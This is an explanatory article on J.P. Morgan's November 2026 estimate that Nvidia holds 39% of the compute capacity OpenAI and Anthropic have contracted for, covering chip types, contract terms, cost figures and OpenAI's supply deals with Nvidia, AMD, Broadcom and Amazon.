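# J.P. Morgan's November 2026 analysis of OpenAI's and Anthropic's move to chips other than Nvidia's

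## AI chips and how AI labs buy computing capacity

AI accelerators are chips built to run AI calculations. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, need hundreds of thousands of them, and for years most came from the American company Nvidia. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have since announced large deals for other suppliers' chips. In November 2026, Michael Cembalest, chair of market and investment strategy at J.P. Morgan Asset Management, put Nvidia's share of the computing capacity these labs have contracted for at 39%, compared with 83% of AI chip revenue from 2023 to 2025, according to 东方财富网's *摩根大通分析师：英伟达AI算力合约份额从83%降至39%* (2026), a Chinese news report on his note. The first figure measures promised capacity and the second measures past spending, so comparing them takes some knowledge of the chips and how labs buy them.

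### What an accelerator does

A language model is a very long list of numbers called weights. To produce a word, a computer multiplies a numerical version of the text so far by those weights, layer after layer. Most multiplications within a layer don't depend on one another, so a chip that does thousands of them at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor. The graphics processing unit, or GPU, which chipmakers first developed for video games, works this way and is general-purpose enough to also forecast weather or simulate molecules. A custom chip is somewhat less versatile because its designers devote the silicon to the calculations one company runs most.

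Training builds a model by repeatedly running text through it, measuring how far each predicted word was from the real one, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months. Thousands of AI chips share the work and exchange results at every step, so they need very fast links between them, and one slow or broken chip can hold up all the others.

Inference is running the finished model for users. The weights stay fixed, and the model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token the chip has to fetch weights from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Accelerators therefore have costly stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. A small group of chips can on its own serve a copy of the model, so a lab can spread inference over many sites and several types of chip. Chen (2026),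 in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, describes inference as the fast-growing segment that brings in the revenue, and describes Nvidia's hold on it as getting stronger.

### The suppliers

Nvidia designs its GPUs, has the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC make them, and sells them mostly inside complete racks. Its newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 GPUs along with CPUs, memory and networking. The main buyers are hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle own around 60% of the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips. Google and Amazon buy Nvidia's GPUs even though they also have their own accelerators.

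AMD is the other large seller of GPUs for AI. Epoch AI relies on estimates that most of AMD's sales in 2024 were to Meta and Microsoft. Analysts at Creative Strategies think AMD's natural customers are those who want a second supplier but do not want to take on a fully custom design. AMD's Helios rack holds 72 GPUs, as Nvidia's does.

Custom chips usually have two designers. The customer decides what the chip should do, and a design partner turns that into a layout that a factory can produce, contributes standard parts such as the circuits that link chips together, and sees the chip through manufacture. The leading design partner is Broadcom, an American chip company. J.P. Morgan's semiconductor analysts give it 80–85% of the market for custom AI chips, and about 90% together with its rival Marvell, according to 李 (2026), in *摩根大通：定制芯片2027年出货占比将超GPU*. Other counts of the pair's combined position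 run from 80%, in Philpot and San Miguel's *The AI ASIC Market, Part 2*, to 95%, in Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). (ASIC, for application-specific integrated circuit, is the industry's name for a custom chip.)

OpenAI and Broadcom have designed a chip called Jalapeno, which OpenAI intends for its own use. The brokerage Bernstein describes Jalapeno as part of a two-rack system of 128 chips optimised for inference, according to a summary of its research by the Chinese news agency 财联社 (*伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本*, 2026).

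Google designs the tensor processing unit (TPU), an accelerator it uses for its own products and rents out through its cloud. Broadcom is also a partner on the TPU, under a supply agreement that runs from 2026 to 2031. According to the trade blog Hashrate Index, outside customers now include Midjourney, Salesforce and Safe Superintelligence, but Anthropic is by far the largest. The Next Web's *Google is building a four-partner chip supply chain to challenge Nvidia* puts Anthropic's commitment at up to one million TPUs, with about 3.5 gigawatts of newer ones from 2027. Epoch AI adds that Broadcom plans to sell TPUs directly to customers such as Anthropic. Anyone dividing capacity among suppliers has to count each of these sales under either Google or Broadcom, but not both.

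Amazon's accelerator is Trainium. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's chip subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, develops it with help from two design companies, Marvell and Alchip, so Broadcom is not the main partner. Amazon uses Trainium itself and rents it to cloud customers, including Anthropic. Despite its name, the chip handles inference as well as training.

Price is one reason to choose custom chips over Nvidia's GPUs. In Bernstein's model, a TPU costs about $22,000 without its memory, compared with nearly $30,000 for a GPU in Nvidia's GB200, the rack generation before Vera Rubin. Bernstein links the gap to profit margins, which it assumes are about 55% at Broadcom and 70% at Nvidia. Hyperscalers also want chips that suit their own workloads and less dependence on GPU supply. But TSMC makes both the custom chips and Nvidia's, so buyers who leave Nvidia still compete for TSMC's manufacturing capacity.

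### CUDA

For a long time, software was the main obstacle to leaving Nvidia. CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007, is a platform for writing programs that run on its GPUs, with a compiler and a large collection of ready-made routines, including fast versions of the multiplications that neural networks need. Researchers wrote their AI code on top of these routines, toolmakers tuned their tools for them, and new engineers learned them because they were already widely used. CUDA code does not run directly on other companies' accelerators, so a customer who wanted to switch had to rewrite or retune the parts that determine speed, then check that the model still behaved as before. That work could easily cost more than a cheaper chip saved. Hashrate Index points out that code optimised for Google's TPUs is also expensive to move, so a lab that leaves Nvidia for Google may become dependent on Google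 instead. The benchmarks discussed later bear on how much switching costs a frontier lab today.

### The gigawatt and its price

Companies usually announce large compute deals in gigawatts rather than numbers of chips. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a gigawatt of compute is data-centre capacity that draws that much electricity. Power is now a bottleneck as well as chips, according to Hess's *Nvidia invests up to US$3B in Lancium* (2026), which covers Nvidia's investment in a developer of data-centre sites. Gigawatts also suit deals that run for many years, because the power each chip draws changes between generations. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, draws up to 700 watts, while a Rubin GPU draws 2,300, according to MUFG's *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026). A lab therefore knows how large a site to prepare for 2029 if it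 orders a gigawatt of compute, but not if it orders a million unspecified chips.

Companies mean different things by "gigawatt". Some count only the power that reaches the computing equipment, while others count the power used by the whole site, including cooling. Epoch AI uses a ratio of 1.14 between the two, so a gigawatt in one announcement can be about 14% larger than in another.

The amount of computing a gigawatt provides also depends on the chips it powers. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, found that early Vera Rubin racks running the model DeepSeek R1 delivered 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as GB200 racks. Dividing the peak speeds by the power draws listed in *AI Value Chain*, a Bernstein note by Rasgon, Zhu and colleagues (2026), gives a smaller gain of about twofold. By either measure, a supplier's share of announced gigawatts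 can differ a good deal from its share of the computing that labs eventually get.

Bernstein estimated on 5 October 2026 that a gigawatt of Vera Rubin capacity costs about $39.5 billion to build, according to 财联社. In its calculation, each rack draws 220 kilowatts and racks account for about 78% of a site's power, so the site needs about 281 kilowatts per rack and a gigawatt supports 3,557 racks. At $7.52 million each, the racks cost $26.8 billion. Land, buildings, electrical equipment and cooling add $12.7 billion.

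The GPUs are the largest single cost. Bernstein prices them at $55,000 each, or $3.96 million per rack, about 53% of the rack's cost. At 3,557 racks per gigawatt, the GPUs cost roughly $14 billion, a little over a third of the total cost. Including the high-bandwidth memory, which Bernstein prices separately, they cost about $16.6 billion, or 42% of the total.

| System | Accelerators per system | Cost per system | Cost to build 1 GW |
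|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | $7.52 million | $39.5 billion |
| Google TPU v7 | 64 | $2.69 million | $39.0 billion |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | $4.13 million | $36.5 billion |
| AMD Helios | 72 | $7.33 million | $35.7 billion |
| OpenAI Jalapeno | 128 | $5.03 million | $34.6 billion |

A TPU system costs little more than a third as much as a Rubin rack, but it draws only about 80 kilowatts, so a gigawatt takes 9,783 of them and the total cost is nearly the same. Moving a gigawatt from Nvidia to Google therefore changes whom a lab pays far more than it changes the cost of building. These figures don't show whether the lab gets the same amount of computing in return. They are also less certain for Google and OpenAI, which publish less about their hardware than Nvidia does, and Bernstein's comparison does not cover Trainium.

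Such estimates go out of date quickly. In June Rasgon and colleagues put the Vera Rubin figure at $47 billion, and Bernstein cut it within four months, largely because it lowered its assumptions about memory prices and storage per rack. The October figure has some independent support. Goldman Sachs assumes $80,500 and 3,000 watts per Rubin GPU, $15 million per megawatt for the data centre and $2,500 per kilowatt for new power supply. Those inputs also come to about $40 billion for a site that draws one gigawatt in all.

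### Buying, renting and commissioning

According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*, most frontier labs do not own the chips they use. xAI, Elon Musk's lab and now part of SpaceX, is an exception. Its two large data centres around Memphis held the equivalent of about 550,000 H100s at the end of 2025. An owner pays up front and bears the risk that the hardware has a short useful life. In Epoch AI's model of a hyperscaler's data centre with GB200 racks, a gigawatt costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, but about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years.

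AI labs usually rent computing capacity. For example, Oracle buys Nvidia GPUs, installs them at a campus in Abilene, Texas, and rents the capacity to OpenAI, its largest cloud customer. Nvidia's customer is Oracle, so OpenAI's commitment leads to Nvidia sales only through Oracle's orders. Google and Amazon run both Nvidia's chips and their own, so when a lab rents from either company, the announcement may not specify which chips the lab will use.

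Rents are much lower on long leases. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has put the rent for a gigawatt at $40 billion a year. *Adding It Up* (Collins, 2026) found that this matches what builders disclose for deals of three to six months, but that contracts of five years or more cost roughly $10–20 billion a year. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reports prices of up to $50 billion for large blocks available soon. Bernstein's figure is similar to Huang's, but it is a one-off construction cost rather than a yearly rent.

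A lab can also commission its own chip, as OpenAI has done with Broadcom. The lab pays for much of the design before any chips are made, and recovers the money only if it uses a great many of them. Creative Strategies judges custom chips most attractive when the workload is stable enough to justify controlling the design. That condition is hard to meet for a lab whose models change every few months, but easier for inference on a model family whose basic structure stays the same. The Information has reported that Anthropic has held talks with Samsung about manufacturing a custom chip. A lab that commissions chips also has to own or rent a building and a power supply for them.

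### From letter of intent to take-or-pay

Whichever route a lab takes, the legal commitment behind an announced number can range from almost none to an unconditional debt. In a letter of intent, one of the weakest forms, both sides say they intend to sign a contract and outline its terms. Either can normally walk away, though some clauses, such as confidentiality, may be binding.

An option binds only the supplier, which must provide the capacity on agreed terms if the lab asks for it by a certain date. If the lab declines, it loses only what it paid for the option. Announcements of "up to" a certain number of gigawatts often include capacity under option.

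A firm order obliges the lab to buy, usually on conditions such as a delivery date or a test that the equipment must pass. Some orders also include a right to cancel for a fee. Buyers can delay or cancel even very large orders. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta each ordered $10 billion or more of Nvidia's Blackwell racks, the generation that includes the GB200. Epoch AI notes that buyers cancelled or delayed at least some of those orders after the racks had problems with heat.

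The strongest promise a lab can make is a take-or-pay contract, in which it agrees to pay for a set amount of capacity even if it doesn't use it. A cloud company can borrow against this contract to build the data centre if lenders believe the lab will be able to pay.

Headline totals add agreements of different kinds together, including letters of intent and take-or-pay contracts. Suppose a lab signs a letter of intent for six gigawatts of one supplier's chips and a take-or-pay contract for four gigawatts of another's. The first supplier has 60% of the announced capacity, but the lab isn't bound to pay for any of that supplier's chips.

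## What J.P. Morgan counted and what it found

The 39% figure comes from *The Icarus Files: What's next for Nvidia and AI*, which Michael Cembalest published on 14 or 15 November 2026. It is part of *Eye on the Market*, the series of investment notes he has written since 2005. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive a few days earlier for reasons unrelated to chip orders. The board reinstated him on 23 November.

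According to 东方财富网, the note covers computing infrastructure that frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have already arranged to buy. Nvidia's GPUs make up 39% of it, Broadcom's custom chips 24%, Google's TPUs 16%, AMD's GPUs 15% and Amazon's Trainium 6%.

That report includes no unit, list of deals or cut-off date, and the words "such as" leave open which other labs Cembalest included, if any. The choice of labs could change the result considerably. Including xAI, whose Memphis data centres run on Nvidia's GPUs, would raise Nvidia's share, while including Google, which trains its Gemini models on TPUs, would lower it. It is also unclear whether a letter of intent counted as much as a signed contract. A heading over other press coverage of the note quotes "Only 28%", but that figure matches none of the five shares and its meaning is unclear.

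The shares cover what AI labs plan to use and leave out what cloud companies buy for everyone else, so they don't support 东方财富网's conclusion that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have switched to AMD or to chips they design with Broadcom. 东方财富网 calls the three former Nvidia customers, but the cloud companies still buy from Nvidia. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre sales in its latest quarter, according to *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026).

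### Cembalest's earlier notes

By September 2024, when Nvidia had about 90% of the market for advanced AI chips, Cembalest was warning that the company would face more competition. He worried more about whether AI spending would pay off. In *A severe case of COVIDIA*, he wrote that adequate returns would require a shift towards inference for corporate customers within 12 to 18 months. He later connected that shift to the choice of chip, since inference is often the kind of repetitive, high-volume work that custom chips can do well.

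In *Smothering heights*, his outlook for 2026, Cembalest (2026) asked whether the "moat" that protects the leading AI companies from competitors is indestructible. He concentrated on four risks: too little electricity in the US, China catching up by its own efforts, Taiwan, and disappointing hyperscaler profits after $1.3 trillion of capital spending and research. A move by AI labs to other chips wasn't among them. In *Abandon ship*, published in May, he still treated AI as the main force behind US share prices.

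In June, Cembalest's *Semiquincententacles* (2026) discussed Nvidia's dominance as one of several ways in which investors in US stocks depend on a few companies. He drew on J.P. Morgan's equity researchers, who thought the economics of custom chips were improving relative to Nvidia's GPUs. Hyperscalers that use their own chips report that these cost 30–40% less to buy and run than GPUs. Amazon claims a 30% saving for its Trainium3 systems over Nvidia's GB300 racks when both calculate with 8-bit numbers. These figures come from the chips' owners, and Amazon has a commercial interest in promoting Trainium3.

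Cembalest gave more weight to Anthropic's commitment to run Claude on Trainium for the next decade, which he called the "strongest third-party endorsement" of custom chips to date. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so the endorsement is not fully independent. Still, a lab that expects to depend on a chip for ten years has strong reasons to check that it works.

Cembalest expected future data centres to use both GPUs and custom chips. He noted that Huang had cited at least $1 trillion of demand for Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin products through the end of 2027. He expected labs to keep GPUs for frontier research and other work that needs flexibility, and to use custom chips for large, predictable training and inference jobs. Anthropic already divides its work among Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and Cembalest thought others might do the same.

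In *Rear Window*, Cembalest (2026) said that by September some of his warnings had proved right, including that a bubble in semiconductor and memory stocks would collapse and that Oracle's shares and debt were overpriced. The Oracle warning matters for the lab count because Oracle leases out the largest block of capacity in it.

Anthropic's filing for its share offering was public by 29 October, when Downing (2026) described it in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, so Cembalest had time to use it in the November note. The final prospectus for an offering lists the banks that sell the shares, so readers can check there whether J.P. Morgan's investment bank has a role. The investment bank is a separate business from the asset-management arm, where Cembalest works.

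### The count he published in June

The June note also contains a chart of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing commitments in gigawatts, which is the best available guide to how Cembalest made the November count. For OpenAI, he listed 10 gigawatts from Stargate, its data-centre programme with Oracle, 6 of AMD's MI450 GPUs, 2 from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and 0.75 from Cerebras, a smaller American chipmaker. For Anthropic, he listed 5 gigawatts from AWS, 3.5 from Google and Broadcom together, 2 more from Google, 0.3 from SpaceX, and about 2 that Anthropic had arranged before April. The two companies' commitments total about 31.5 gigawatts.

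Some of these numbers are estimates, including the 2 gigawatts from Google. Cembalest started with a payment of $200 billion over five years, or $40 billion a year. He assumed that a 10-megawatt pod of Google's Ironwood TPUs rents for $22,100 an hour, or about $194 million a year. At that price, $40 billion pays for roughly 207 pods, or 2.1 gigawatts. He gives a range of 1–2 gigawatts in the text and uses 2 in the chart. The estimate may overlap with the 3.5 gigawatts from Google and Broadcom. He dates the 2-gigawatt deal to June, but a chart in the same note, with data from 21 May, already includes a $200 billion commitment from Anthropic to Google.

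Two of OpenAI's biggest announcements have no entry of their own in June: its October 2025 agreement with Broadcom for 10 gigawatts of custom chips, and a letter of intent for 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, under which Nvidia might invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Huang has said the $100 billion was never a commitment, according to AllMind's *Nvidia CEO denies ‘nonsense’ report he’s unhappy with OpenAI*.

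Most entries in the June chart list a landlord instead of a chip. Cembalest had to decide which chips each landlord would install to calculate shares for Nvidia, TPUs and Trainium from a chart like this. A different judgement about one large site could move several percentage points from one supplier to another.

### Rebuilding the November total

OpenAI has agreed to take 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs. If that deal accounts for all of AMD's 15% share in the November analysis, the total is 6 ÷ 0.15, or 40 gigawatts, and Nvidia's share is 15.6 gigawatts. The table lists the other amounts beside the June entries that seem to correspond. Cembalest did not publish gigawatts for November, so these figures are inferred from his percentages.

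| Chips | November share | Implied capacity | Likely entries in the June count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | 39% | 15.6 GW | Stargate 10 GW, SpaceX 0.3 GW |
| Broadcom custom chips | 24% | 9.6 GW | none |
| Google TPUs | 16% | 6.4 GW | Google and Broadcom 3.5 GW, Google 2 GW |
| AMD GPUs | 15% | 6.0 GW | AMD 6 GW |
| Amazon Trainium | 6% | 2.4 GW | AWS 7 GW for both labs |

Broadcom's row gives some support to the method. Its 9.6 gigawatts are close to the 10 that OpenAI announced with Broadcom, and rounding can explain the difference. A share that rounds to 15% is between 14.5% and 15.5%, so AMD's 6 gigawatts imply a total of 38.7 to 41.4 gigawatts. If Broadcom's 24% is the 10-gigawatt deal, the total is between 40.8 and 42.6 gigawatts. A total of about 41 gigawatts fits both ranges.

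This match doesn't show whether J.P. Morgan counted gigawatts or dollars of construction cost. Both would give almost the same proportions, because Bernstein's cost estimates per gigawatt for AMD's system and OpenAI's Broadcom chip are within about 3% of each other. Gigawatts are more likely, since Cembalest used them in June and the deals are in gigawatts.

The TPU row also fits fairly well. The two Google entries from June total 5.5 gigawatts, and part of what Anthropic arranged before April could account for the rest.

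Trainium's 6% share is smaller than the labs' AWS capacity would suggest. In June the two labs had 7 gigawatts from AWS between them, which would be about 17% of a 40-gigawatt total. Cembalest may have counted only the AWS capacity with a firm delivery date, or assumed that AWS would use Nvidia's GPUs for much of the 7 gigawatts. Either way, the small share is hard to reconcile with how strongly he had emphasized Anthropic's Trainium commitment five months earlier.

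Nvidia's row is the most important and the least certain. The 15.6 gigawatts could include Stargate's 10 or the 10 in the letter of intent, but not both in full unless they overlap. They may overlap, since GPUs Nvidia supplies under the letter could go into buildings Oracle runs.

If Stargate accounts for 10 gigawatts, Microsoft could account for most of the remainder. The gigawatt chart has no entry for Microsoft, but the June note puts OpenAI's spending commitment to it at $280 billion and Anthropic's at $30 billion. Collins estimates that long contracts cost roughly $10–20 billion per gigawatt a year. Assuming a five-year term, which is a guess, the combined $310 billion would rent about 3 to 6 gigawatts, roughly enough to fill the gap if Microsoft supplied Nvidia's GPUs.

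Cerebras seems to have dropped out of the count between June and November. Its 0.75 gigawatts would be about 2% of the total, but the five published shares add up to 100%. Cembalest may have left it out or counted it under another supplier, or its share could be just small enough for rounding to hide.

This reconstruction assumes that AMD's share comes from a single deal. If the labs had ordered 8 gigawatts from AMD instead of 6, the same percentages would imply a total of 53 gigawatts, with about 21 for Nvidia. That would be enough to cover both Stargate and the letter of intent.

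### How much depends on single deals

The reconstructed total is about 40 gigawatts, so a single 10-gigawatt announcement makes up a quarter of it. Each row of the next table shows how adding or removing one deal from that total changes Nvidia's share.

| Change to the count | Nvidia | Total | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 15.6 GW | 40.0 GW | 39% |
| Remove a 10 GW letter of intent with Nvidia | 5.6 GW | 30.0 GW | 19% |
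| Move 5 GW from Nvidia to Trainium | 10.6 GW | 40.0 GW | 27% |
| Add 5 GW of Trainium | 15.6 GW | 45.0 GW | 35% |
| Add a 10 GW letter of intent with Nvidia | 25.6 GW | 50.0 GW | 51% |
| Remove Broadcom's custom chips | 15.6 GW | 30.4 GW | 51% |

The letter of intent appears twice because it is unclear whether Cembalest counted it. If he did, most of Nvidia's share comes from a document that doesn't bind OpenAI to buy, and the share falls to about 19% without it. If he left it out, counting every announcement would raise Nvidia's share to 51%.

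Trainium matters less. Five more gigawatts would bring its total close to the June figure for AWS but would lower Nvidia's share only to 35%. The effect is larger if those gigawatts are already counted as Nvidia's, because reassigning them would lower Nvidia's total as well as raise Amazon's.

The last row leaves out OpenAI's custom chips, as Cembalest did in June. OpenAI's agreement with Broadcom was already eight months old by then, so the drop in Nvidia's share by November may reflect a change in what he counted as well as new orders. The change in counting alone would lower the share from 51% to 39%.

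The count most favourable to Nvidia includes the letter of intent and excludes Broadcom's chips, which gives Nvidia 63% of the capacity and other suppliers more than a third. By any of these counts, the two labs plan to use a lot of non-Nvidia hardware, though the exact figure of 39% depends on the method.

### Broadcom's part in the TPU

Cembalest lists Broadcom and the TPU separately, although Broadcom helps design TPUs and supplies them. In June he had labelled 3.5 gigawatts of Anthropic's capacity "Google + Broadcom". If that capacity were counted under Broadcom instead of the TPU, Broadcom would have about 33% of the total and the TPU about 7%. If every TPU counted as a Broadcom chip, Broadcom would have 40%, one point more than Nvidia, but this would overstate Broadcom's role because Google also works with other design partners.

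None of this changes Nvidia's 39% share, as long as each gigawatt was counted only once. If both slices included the same 3.5 gigawatts, the true total would be 36.5 gigawatts and Nvidia's share about 43%. Broadcom's slice closely matches its deal with OpenAI, which suggests that Cembalest avoided this mistake and counted Anthropic's TPUs only under Google.

The better grouping depends on what a reader wants to know. Grouping by platform, as Cembalest seems to have done, shows which hardware and software a lab will depend on. An investor in Broadcom would prefer to count the company's work on OpenAI's chip and the TPU together, because Broadcom earns money from both.

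### Why 83% and 39% are not two points on one line

The 83% figure is Nvidia's share of all customers' past spending, while the 39% is its share of a few labs' future capacity, probably in gigawatts. The note therefore doesn't show that Nvidia's share has dropped from 83% to 39%.

Nvidia's share of revenue can differ from its share of capacity. Suppose, for illustration, that Nvidia earned $35 billion for each gigawatt of its chips and the other suppliers earned $20 billion. For every 100 gigawatts the labs use, Nvidia would supply 39 and earn $1,365 billion, while the others would supply 61 and earn $1,220 billion. Nvidia would then have about 53% of the revenue from 39% of the capacity.

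At the same prices, a company with 83% of revenue would have supplied about 74% of capacity. On these assumptions, Nvidia's share would drop from 83% to 53% of revenue, or from 74% to 39% of capacity. Both drops are large, but smaller than the 44-point gap between the published figures. Prices alone can't explain that gap, because for 39% of capacity to bring in 83% of revenue, Nvidia would have to earn about 7.6 times as much per gigawatt as its competitors.

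The example probably overstates Nvidia's share of revenue. Bernstein estimates that all the racks in a gigawatt of Vera Rubin capacity cost $26.8 billion. Using that figure instead of $35 billion gives Nvidia a 46% share. It is harder to estimate what the other suppliers earn. Bernstein's prices imply that the TPU systems in a gigawatt cost $26.3 billion, almost as much as Nvidia's racks. If all of that money counted as revenue for the TPU's suppliers, and other custom chips were similar, converting to revenue would hardly change Nvidia's 39%. If only the fees to Google or Broadcom counted, and not the money for memory and other parts, Nvidia's share would be much higher.

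Even after this conversion, the 83% and the 39% cover different kinds of customers. The 83% includes hyperscalers, smaller clouds, governments and ordinary companies, many of which lack both the engineers and the volume of work to justify a custom chip, while OpenAI and Anthropic have both. It would be fairer to compare the 39% with Nvidia's share of the chips these two labs used from 2023 to 2025. That share may have been well below 83%, at least for Anthropic, which was already running some of its work on Google's and Amazon's chips.

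Announcements about the future may also overrepresent custom chips, because a lab has to commit to its own accelerator years ahead but can rent GPUs much later. Some of the Nvidia capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic will use in 2028 may therefore not have been announced yet.

Nvidia's share of accelerator revenue can be compared across years on a single measure. Cembalest reported in June that it was 85% in 2023 and would be about 75% in 2026, using data from the research firm Silicon Analysts. That is a decline of about ten points in three years across the whole market, and an average of 83% for 2023 to 2025 fits the series. The 2026 figure is an estimate from the first quarter, and it reflects little of the labs' largest deals for other suppliers' chips, since much of that hardware arrives only from 2027 onwards.

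## What OpenAI has announced

OpenAI accounts for most of the capacity in Cembalest's count, and most of what outsiders know about its deals comes from announcements by OpenAI and its suppliers. These announcements are good evidence of intent and headline size, but they seldom give the price, the conditions under which either side can leave, or how much capacity OpenAI must pay for if its plans change. Both sides also benefit from announcing a large number, which can help OpenAI raise money and lift a supplier's share price. Some of the deals, especially the one with Nvidia, have changed substantially since the companies announced them.

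### The Nvidia letter of intent and what replaced it

On 22 September 2025 OpenAI and Nvidia (2025) announced a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the systems went into service, and the first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026 on Vera Rubin hardware. The companies expected to settle the details within weeks, according to Edwards's *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI deal has seemingly vanished* (2026). In December Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors there was still no definitive agreement, Fortune (2025) reported. Two months later Huang denied that the $100 billion was ever a commitment.

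By late February 2026 the companies had dropped the framework, and Nvidia planned to invest $30 billion in OpenAI's shares instead, according to eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026). OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published on 27 February, confirmed the investment and listed 3 gigawatts of dedicated inference capacity and 2 gigawatts of training capacity alongside it, all on Vera Rubin. The total was half the capacity in the letter. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI committed to the 5 gigawatts under the terms of Nvidia's stake, which would be firmer than a letter of intent. OpenAI's post mentions only "the use of" the capacity and gives no delivery dates.

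A larger agreement followed on 17 August, when Nvidia (2026) announced that it would back PORTS-Pike, a data-centre campus on and around the site of a former uranium enrichment plant in Ohio. SB Energy, a developer whose investors include SoftBank and OpenAI, will build and own the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. OpenAI has agreed to secure about 8 gigawatts there. The first phase should open in 2028, and construction will continue until 2032. Nvidia has so far secured the first 4.25 gigawatts for its own systems, partly by guaranteeing some of OpenAI's payments, and has an option on the other 3.75.

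The Ohio figures cover only the power for computing equipment, and SB Energy and SoftBank plan at least 10 gigawatts of new generation to supply those 8 gigawatts. The lease covers the building and its power, but the GPUs appear to be a separate purchase. Nvidia says each generation of its hardware at the site could bring in $150–200 billion.

Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* puts OpenAI's total "existing and planned commitments" at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing through 2030, or about 16 if Nvidia takes up the Ohio option. Kress repeated the 12-gigawatt figure on 26 August, in Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). The option accounts for the whole difference, so the 12 gigawatts must already include Ohio's first 4.25. If the 5 gigawatts from February are separate from Ohio's, about 2.75 remain for other sites, perhaps including GPUs that OpenAI already uses.

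The letter of intent never became the contract it described. A share purchase, a long lease and a looser set of commitments replaced it, and by Nvidia's figures they add up to slightly more capacity than the letter did. It is still unclear how much of the 12 gigawatts OpenAI would have to pay for, because Nvidia doesn't separate "existing" from "planned".

Nvidia values the opportunity at roughly $600 billion through 2030. On the August call, Kress said Nvidia could bring in $40 billion in revenue per gigawatt of Vera Rubin. At that rate, 12 gigawatts would be worth $480 billion and 16 would be worth $640 billion, so the $600 billion figure probably assumes that most of the Ohio option goes ahead.

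The hardware is close to its original schedule. Nvidia began production shipments of Vera Rubin in August 2026, though Kress expected demand to exceed supply until at least January 2028, the end of Nvidia's 2028 fiscal year.

### AMD

On 6 October 2025, two weeks after the Nvidia letter, OpenAI and AMD announced an agreement for OpenAI to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs over several chip generations. Deployment of the first gigawatt, using MI450 chips, was due to start in the second half of 2026. AMD also gave OpenAI warrants to buy AMD shares as the deployment grows, which gives OpenAI a financial reason to continue past the first gigawatt.

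The announced size of the AMD deal has not changed since then, unlike that of the Nvidia deal. In an August 2026 interview for Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), Richard Ho, who runs OpenAI's hardware programme, still listed AMD among the suppliers that OpenAI needs. The announcement gave no separate dates for the other 5 gigawatts, which depend on AMD chips that were still in development when the companies signed.

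### Broadcom and OpenAI's own chip

The Broadcom deal came a week after AMD's. OpenAI would design accelerators, and Broadcom would help develop them and supply 10 gigawatts of racks, starting in the second half of 2026 and finishing by the end of 2029. The companies had signed a term sheet for the racks, which summarizes the main terms and usually comes before a full contract, so on paper Broadcom's 10 gigawatts were initially not much firmer than Nvidia's.

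OpenAI and Broadcom have since developed a chip, Jalapeno, which they showed on 24 June 2026. OpenAI (2026) says it took nine months to get from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, and believes this is the fastest development of any advanced chip of its kind. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) say in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that design work began in mid-2024, when OpenAI was first hiring the team, so the nine months probably cover only the later part of the work. A lab starting from nothing should expect a working chip to take about two years, plus several more months before it serves any users.

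Jalapeno is for inference only. TSMC makes it on a 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. Broadcom also provides the networking, and the Canadian manufacturer Celestica works on the boards and racks. OpenAI designed the chip around the way its own products serve models and reduced the movement of data between memory and processor. OpenAI wants the chip to combine the high output of the leading accelerators with response times close to those of the fastest specialised inference machines.

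When OpenAI unveiled its Jalapeno chip, engineering samples were already running models in the lab at the intended speed and power. One was GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a fast coding assistant that OpenAI had been serving on Cerebras hardware. Jalapeno may therefore take over some work from Cerebras hardware rather than Nvidia's.

In August OpenAI released benchmark results for Jalapeno and told Axios that it expected a limited number of systems in 2026 and more capacity in 2027. A second version was well into development and a third was at an earlier stage. On 28 October Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to put the chip into service later in the year. As of December 2026, the chip has therefore been in use for only weeks, if at all, and almost all of the 10 gigawatts is still to come. Much of that capacity will probably use later versions, which OpenAI hasn't finished designing.

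Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spoke in June of gigawatt-scale data centres with Microsoft and other partners "beginning in 2026". OpenAI's phrase "limited number" suggests a much slower start. Fortune (2026) reported that Tan also rated Jalapeno as good as Nvidia's Blackwell chips or Google's TPUs, but Broadcom sells the chip.

### Amazon and Cerebras

OpenAI's first contract with AWS, from November 2025, was worth $38 billion and gave it access to Nvidia GPUs in Amazon's data centres. In February 2026, on the day Amazon announced an investment in OpenAI, the two companies expanded the contract by $100 billion over eight years. Under the expansion, OpenAI committed to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, including Trainium3 and its successor, Trainium4.

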